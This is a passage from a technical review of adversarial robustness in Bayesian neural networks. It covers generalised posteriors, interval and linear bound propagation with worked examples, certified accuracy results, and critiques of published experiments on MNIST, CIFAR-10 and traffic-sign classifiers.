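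Their check of the approximation shows how much the results vary. They trained on MNIST with the average log-likelihood and with a tighter bound on the true objective, drawing K attacked versions of each image. The table gives the robust accuracy under PGD at an ℓ2 perturbation size of 2, with standard deviations in brackets:

| K | Average log-likelihood | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% (27) | 71% (24) |
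| 5 | 77% (15) | 63% (14) |
| 10 | 76% (19) | 71% (2) |
| 50 | 83% (14) | 74% (9) |

With K = 1, the two objectives are identical, so the 4-point difference in the first row must be due to chance. Arce and colleagues conclude that the looser objective is at least as good, and that noise in the gradients limits training more than the looseness of the bound does. The first column supports the second conclusion, since accuracy rises from 67% to 83% with more draws. But with standard deviations this large, it would take many runs to show that a method improves accuracy by a few points.

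### Whether the result is still a posterior

Feng and colleagues object that changing the training data or the objective gives up the link to the exact posterior. The vanishing-gradient theorem, one of the arguments that BNNs are inherently robust, is about the posterior given clean data, so the robustness of an adversarially trained BNN is not evidence for it. If the protection comes from attacked training images, a network with a single set of weights can get it too.

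The usual reply draws on generalised Bayesian inference. The ordinary posterior is the distribution q that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(w)}\big[\text{loss}(w, D)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)$$

when the loss is the negative log-likelihood. The generalised approach allows any loss, and the solution is always proportional to p(w) exp(−loss). The result is known as a Gibbs posterior. On this view, a modeller who expects attacks should choose a loss that includes them. Sabanayagam and colleagues define their robust posterior in this way, and Arce and colleagues show that their practical training objective also leads to a Gibbs posterior.

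Arce and colleagues also make the stronger claim that their framework is fully Bayesian. With the exact average over the channel, Bayes' rule gives a genuine posterior, but for a different model of the data, in which an attack altered every training image before the label was produced. This is false for MNIST, where the training images are clean and an attack would not change the true digit. Their other defence assumes a more realistic order of events, in which the label depends on the clean input and the attacker acts afterwards. They prove that the two defences generally make different predictions.

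Even this stronger claim requires a channel that does not depend on the label. For any fixed image and weights, a likelihood's probabilities for the possible labels must add up to one. Suppose a network gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. An attacker can lower the first probability to 0.6 if the first class is correct, or the second to 0.02 if the second class is correct. The worst-case "likelihoods" of the two labels then add up to only 0.62. They still define a loss and a Gibbs posterior, but not a probability model for the labels. Arce and colleagues let the channel depend on the label when they recover standard adversarial training, so that case needs the generalised reading.

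The difference matters in practice, as the linear model shows. The worst-case likelihood of Sabanayagam and colleagues also adds up to less than one over all values of y. Dividing it by its total, which depends on θ, would make it a proper likelihood. If ε‖θ‖ is a tenth of the noise's standard deviation and the residuals have the assumed distribution, the attack adds 0.085 to the average loss per data point. The division subtracts 0.083, which removes almost all of the average penalty. In this example, the protection therefore depends on using a posterior that is not an ordinary Bayesian one.

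Ye and Zhu's Bayesian Adversarial Learning (2018) alternates between drawing weights w that have a low loss L on an attacked dataset D̃ and drawing an attacked dataset on which those weights have a high loss. This resembles Gibbs sampling, which draws each unknown in turn given the others and requires all these draws to come from one joint distribution. Arce and colleagues prove that no such distribution exists here. The rule for the weights requires the joint distribution to contain the factor exp(−L), with any other factor depending on w alone or D̃ alone. The rule for the attacker requires exp(+L). To satisfy both, the factor that depends on D̃ alone would have to contain exp(2L), which is impossible because L also depends on w. The proof shows only that the method does not sample from a valid posterior, and Arce and colleagues do not comment on how well it works in practice.

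## Training with worst-case bounds, and certificates of robustness

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within ε changes the model's prediction. A failed attack does not prove this, because another attack might succeed. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which such a proof exists. It is a lower bound on accuracy under the worst attack, whereas robust accuracy measured by running attacks is an upper bound. The simplest way to obtain certificates is interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes a range for each neuron from the ranges in the previous layer.

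### Pushing a box of inputs through a network

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output m, the gap between the logits of the correct class and its only rival:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\;2x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\;x_1 + x_2 - 0.6), \qquad m = h_1 - h_2 .$$

At the input (0.5, 0.2), m is 0.7, so the prediction is correct. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the attacker can choose any point in the box where x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3.

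If x lies in a box with centre c and half-width r, the weighted sums Wx + b lie in a box with centre Wc + b and half-width |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of W's entries. ReLU never reverses the order of two values, so applying it to both ends of each range gives the new range.

| Neuron | Centre | Half-width | Range before ReLU | Range after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 to 1.1 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
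| Second | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.3 |

The output m is therefore at least 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 and at most 1.1. It is positive throughout the box, so no perturbation within 0.1 changes the prediction.

The exact range of m is 0.4 to 1.0. IBP gives a wider range because it combines the smallest h₁, at (0.4, 0.3), with the largest h₂, at (0.6, 0.3), although no single input produces both. At ε = 0.15, the IBP lower bound falls to −0.05 and the certificate fails, but the true minimum is still 0.25. An image without a certificate may therefore be robust. The gap between the IBP range and the exact range grows from layer to layer.

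Linear bound propagation (LBP) reduces the slack by bounding each neuron with linear functions of the input instead of two numbers. In the example, h₂ never exceeds 0.75(x₁ + x₂ − 0.6) + 0.075 inside the first box. This gives m ≥ 1.25x₁ − 1.75x₂ + 0.375, which is at least 0.35 in the box. At ε = 0.15, LBP gives a lower bound of 0.15, so it certifies robustness where IBP cannot. For a network with K hidden layers, LBP takes roughly K times as much computation as IBP.

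### When the weights are intervals too

A mean-field posterior contains infinitely many networks, so nobody can check them one at a time. Giving each weight a range, as well as each input, makes it possible to bound the output for all the networks in this weight box at once. The largest and smallest values of a weight times an input are always among the four products of their end points.

Suppose every weight in the example can differ from its stated value by up to 0.1, while the biases stay fixed. The first weight then lies between 1.9 and 2.1, and its product with x₁ between 0.76 and 1.26. The product of the second weight and x₂ lies between −0.33 and −0.09. The first neuron's range widens from 0.5–1.1 to 0.43–1.17. After the remaining steps, the lower bound on m is −0.04, so the certificate for ε = 0.1 no longer holds. With weight ranges of ±0.05, the bound is 0.08, which certifies every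 network in the smaller weight box.

LBP needs straight-line bounds on these products too. Let W be a weight with lower end W_L, and z its input with lower end z_L. Since (W − W_L)(z − z_L) is never negative, expanding it gives

$$Wz \;\ge\; W_L z + W z_L - W_L z_L ,$$

and a similar argument gives an upper bound.

### The robust likelihood

Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, used such bounds during training. Their robust likelihood mixes the ordinary probability of the correct class with the lowest probability it can take within ε:

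$$p_{\text{robust}}(y \mid x, w) = \lambda\, p(y \mid x, w) + (1-\lambda) \min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} p(y \mid x', w).$$

In their main experiments, λ was 0.25. The exact minimum is too expensive to compute, so they replaced it with a lower bound from IBP. For variational inference, each training step works as follows:

1. Draw one weight vector from the approximate posterior.
2. Compute the ordinary class probabilities for a batch of images.
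3. Push the ε-box around each image through this network.
4. Take the lower end of the correct class's logit and the upper ends of the other logits, and apply the softmax. The result is a lower bound on the correct class's probability.
5. Mix the two probabilities, take the logarithm, subtract the KL term, and update the means and standard deviations.

The network in step 1 has fixed weights, so training needs no weight intervals. For HMC, the mixed likelihood enters the potential energy, and the rest of the algorithm stays the same. Wicker and colleagues started these HMC runs from a network they had already trained by gradient descent.

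In the two-neuron example at ε = 0.1, the ordinary probability is 0.67 and the IBP lower bound is 0.55, so the robust likelihood is 0.25 × 0.67 + 0.75 × 0.55 = 0.58. The robust likelihood of the other label is 0.27. The two sum to 0.85 instead of 1, so training gives a generalised posterior, as with other worst-case losses.

The mixture also limits the penalty for an unprotected image. If a network assigns probability 1 to the correct class on the clean image but the lower bound is zero, its loss is −log 0.25, about 1.39. Averaging the two logarithms instead would make the loss infinite. Training can therefore leave some difficult images unprotected at a limited penalty, which a lower λ increases. On MNIST, reducing λ from 0.75 to 0.25 raised the certified accuracy of Bayes by Backprop by about 50 percentage points.

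PGD could also estimate the minimum, but it may miss the worst point. Training would then raise an overestimate of the minimum instead of a guaranteed lower bound.

### Certified accuracy

To certify a trained BNN, Wicker and colleagues fixed a set of posterior draws and ran IBP on each network. Across the draws, they averaged the lower bound for the correct class and the upper bound for each other class. If the correct class's average lower bound exceeds every other class's average upper bound, no perturbation within ε can change the averaged prediction. The proof covers only those draws. If the defender draws new weights for each prediction, the guarantee is only statistical and has some probability of error.

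| Dataset | ε tested | Customary ε | Highest certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.3 | 75% |
| FashionMNIST | 0.1 | 0.1 | 73% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1/255 | 8/255 | 50% |

The networks for MNIST and FashionMNIST had one hidden layer of 512 neurons. The CIFAR-10 network was small and convolutional, and its accuracy on unaltered images was around 60%.

Training with PGD instead of IBP made little difference to accuracy under PGD attack on MNIST, which was about 80% either way. But the certified accuracy was zero after PGD training, as it was after ordinary training. This does not prove that those networks were vulnerable, since bounds are often very loose on networks not trained to keep them tight. To make the comparison fairer, Wicker and colleagues also used linear bounds to find the largest perturbation they could certify for each image. On average, it was about twice as large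 after IBP training as after ordinary or PGD training.

The highest certified accuracies on MNIST and CIFAR-10 came from SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights that ordinary gradient descent passes through. The experiments compared several approximate posteriors, but not a non-Bayesian network trained with the same bounds. So they show that one can train a certifiable BNN, but not that the distribution over weights contributes to the certificate.

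### The faults in the attack

Feng and colleagues found that the code for the 2021 experiments applied the softmax twice and averaged the gradients of separate losses. For HMC on FashionMNIST at ε = 0.1, the reported accuracy under attack was 40%, and they expect it to be about 6% after correction. They do not report rerunning the attack on that network or state which training method it used. Their own undefended HMC network had similarly low accuracy under attack in their benchmark, so the estimate is plausible for ordinary training.

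These faults can inflate accuracy under attack, but they do not affect a valid certificate, because it involves no attack. If IBP correctly certifies 73% of the test images, no improved attack can bring accuracy below 73%. The estimate of 6% can therefore apply only to a network with certified accuracy of 6% or less.

The faults could still affect the comparison between training methods. If the training code used the same faulty PGD attack, the PGD-trained networks learned from images that were too easy, and a correct attack might have produced a better baseline. Certification code can also contain errors, so it is sensible to run a strong attack on the certified images, since a single successful attack would prove the certificate wrong.

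### Two meanings of robustness for a BNN

Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, separated two guarantees. Probabilistic robustness is the posterior probability of drawing a network that is safe against every perturbation within ε:

$$P_{\text{safe}} = \Pr_{w \sim p(w \mid D)}\big[\,f(x'; w)\ \text{is correct for all}\ x'\ \text{within}\ \varepsilon\ \text{of}\ x\,\big].$$

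Decision robustness concerns the averaged prediction and holds if the class with the highest posterior predictive probability stays the same for every x′ within ε.

A model can do well on one guarantee and badly on the other. Suppose that a posterior consists of three equally likely networks for a two-class problem, and that the same perturbation is the worst one for all three. The table shows the probability that each network then gives to the correct class:

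| Posterior | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | P_safe | Average | Decision robust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1/3 | 0.62 | Yes |
| B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 2/3 | 0.38 | No |

In posterior A, the average prediction is correct because one confidently correct network outweighs two that are narrowly wrong. In posterior B, most of the networks are safe, but one confident mistake makes the average wrong. Decision robustness is the relevant guarantee for the usual BNN prediction, which averages over the posterior. Probabilistic robustness suits a system that uses a single network drawn from the posterior.

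The gap is even wider if the networks have different weaknesses. Suppose each of three networks gives the correct class a probability of 0.2 under its own worst perturbation but 0.9 under the other two networks' worst perturbations. Every network is unsafe, so P_safe is zero. If no other perturbation lowers the average probability further, it never falls below (0.2 + 0.9 + 0.9)/3 = 0.67, so the decision is robust.

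Averaging is supposed to give this kind of protection, but a certificate that bounds each network separately does not capture it. Such a method averages the three worst cases, gets 0.2, and fails to certify robustness. To account for diversity, a method has to bound the average with the same perturbation applied to every network.

### Adding up boxes of weights

The 2023 method handles both guarantees with the same procedure:

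1. Draw a weight vector and put a box around it, extending a chosen number of standard deviations in each direction.
2. Compute the probability of this box under the posterior. For a mean-field Gaussian, this is the product of one interval probability per weight.
3. Push the input box and the weight box through the network together, using IBP or LBP.
4. Repeat with other weight boxes that do not overlap, or correct the sum for any overlap.

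For probabilistic robustness, the total probability of the provably safe boxes is a lower bound on P_safe, and one minus the total probability of the provably unsafe boxes is an upper bound. An attack can help find unsafe boxes, since a box is unsafe if every network in it misclassifies the same perturbed image.

For decision robustness, the lower bound is found by multiplying each box's probability by the lowest class probability in that box and adding the results. Suppose two boxes cover 60% and 30% of the posterior, and the correct class has a probability of at least 0.9 in the first and 0.7 in the second. The uncovered 10% counts as zero, so the averaged probability is at least 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.75. For an upper bound, the uncovered part counts as one.

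The calculation is simpler with HMC, which approximates the posterior with N draws, so each box shrinks to a single point with probability 1/N. The certificate holds for those draws, which may still represent the exact posterior poorly.

### How large a box must be

With a Gaussian posterior, a box has to be wide in every direction to contain much probability. The table shows how much of the posterior lies in a box of ±2.5 standard deviations centred on the mean, and how wide the box must be to contain 80%:

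| Number of weights | Probability of the ±2.5 box | Half-width needed for 80% (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.0004% | 3.7 |
| 100,000 | practically zero | 4.7 |

The required width grows slowly, but a wider box loosens the bounds at every layer, so either training has to keep the bounds tight over the whole box or the posterior has to be narrow.

This calculation conflicts with the published results. For MNIST, Wicker and colleagues report using five boxes of ±2.5 standard deviations on a network with about 100,000 weights. By their own formula, these boxes would contain almost none of the posterior, so the lower bounds would be close to zero, but the reported bounds are far higher. The aircraft and traffic-sign experiments have the same mismatch. The software may define the margin or compute the probability differently from the paper, so the variational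 results need checking before anyone relies on them as proofs. The HMC bounds do not depend on this calculation.

### Reported results and running times

These are the main variational results from 2023:

| Task | Perturbation size | Reported result | Average time per bound or image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 0.016 to 0.05, depending on the input | 74% of input regions safe, 21% unsafe, the rest undecided | 0.5 seconds |
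| Strength of concrete | 0.03 | P_safe above 0.7 for a typical input | 1.7 seconds |
| Power plant output | 0.18 | P_safe above 0.7 for most inputs | 1.5 seconds |
| MNIST | 0.075 | Lower bound for the correct class above 0.5 on average | 25 seconds |
| Traffic signs, two classes | 2/255 | 54% of 250 images certified correct | 34 seconds |

The aircraft system consists of 40 small BNNs that recommend a turn when another aircraft approaches. Wicker and colleagues divided all its possible inputs into 1.8 million regions. They called a region safe if P_safe was provably above 0.98 and unsafe if it was provably below 0.05. From these results and the system's 92% accuracy, they concluded that about 18% of its decisions were correct but not robust. A test on individual points would have missed this. The two sets of 1.8 million bounds took 61 hours to compute on parallel hardware. With HMC, each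 bound took 0.07 seconds.

The traffic-sign network was the largest, a convolutional network with 471,000 parameters. It needed training with the robust likelihood, which reduced its test accuracy to 72% on a problem where guessing gives about 50%. Without that training, accuracy was 98%, but no images could be certified.

A later version of *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* reports a different balance between accuracy and guarantees. A network that classified three types of traffic sign was 96% accurate, with useful guarantees up to ε = 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is about a quarter of the smallest change an ordinary 8-bit image file can store.

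The later experiments also tested how the bounds change with network and input size. With the robust likelihood and ε = 0.03 on MNIST, the lower bounds on P_safe began to fall only when the networks had three layers and were fairly wide. With ordinary training, one-layer networks had high bounds at ε = 0.001, but deeper ones did not. For chest X-rays, the bounds fell sharply as the resolution rose. They were still informative at 128 × 128 pixels (16,384 inputs), but at 224 × 224 the method could not certify anything useful.

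### Certificates for uncertainty

Upper bounds on the class probabilities can guarantee that a BNN remains uncertain about an unfamiliar image. If no class probability can exceed the chosen acceptance threshold anywhere within ε of the image, an attacker restricted to that range cannot make the system accept it.

Wicker and colleagues tested this on an MNIST network with photographs of clothing and a threshold of 0.4. They report guarantees up to ε = 0.06 and none at 0.10. Feng and colleagues' attacks made out-of-distribution images look familiar to MNIST networks, but they used the usual, much larger budget, so the two results are compatible.

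With a threshold of 0.55, the two-class traffic-sign network was provably uncertain about 398 of 400 images of random noise, eight of ten nonsense signs and nine of ten foreign signs, though the last two samples are very small. In the later version, a network for chest X-rays was provably uncertain about many more handwritten digits than items of clothing at very small ε, so success on one kind of unfamiliar image may not carry over to another.

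### Tighter bounds and statistical guarantees

Other researchers have tried to avoid the looseness of weight boxes. *BNN-DP* (Adams and colleagues, 2023) uses dynamic programming to propagate bounds through the hidden values one layer at a time. According to Wicker and colleagues, this gives more precise bounds than weight boxes, but only for decision robustness. *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Batten and colleagues, 2024) covers only probabilistic robustness. It uses mixed integer linear programming, an optimisation method that can treat the on and off states of a ReLU as separate cases. An earlier method by Berrada and colleagues (2021) requires every weight to have a limited range, which excludes Gaussian posteriors unless their tails are cut off.

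A statistical estimate avoids weight boxes. One draws networks from the posterior, checks each with IBP or LBP, and calculates the share that are provably safe. By Hoeffding's inequality, 1,060 draws are enough to estimate this share to within 5 percentage points with 99% confidence, whatever the number of weights. Raising the confidence to 99.9999% takes about 2,900 draws.

Cardelli and colleagues took a statistical approach to robustness guarantees in 2019. Wicker and colleagues object that such guarantees may be insufficient for safety-critical systems because they have some probability of being wrong. But that probability can be made very small with modest extra computation, and the statistical estimate avoids the problem of boxes that contain almost none of the posterior.

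### Certified sizes compared with attack sizes

Feng and colleagues remark that certified guarantees generally hold only for perturbations much smaller than the usual ones. This is true of BNNs on CIFAR-10, where the certified accuracy of 50% is for an eighth of the usual ε, and on MNIST, where the certified accuracy of 75% is for a third of it. On FashionMNIST, however, the certified accuracy of 73% is for the usual ε of 0.1, at which PGD reduced the accuracy of every undefended network in their benchmark to below 10%.

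The certified networks are also small. The largest described here has 471,000 parameters and distinguishes two classes, while the ResNet-18 networks that Feng and colleagues attacked on CIFAR-10 have about 11 million parameters and distinguish ten.
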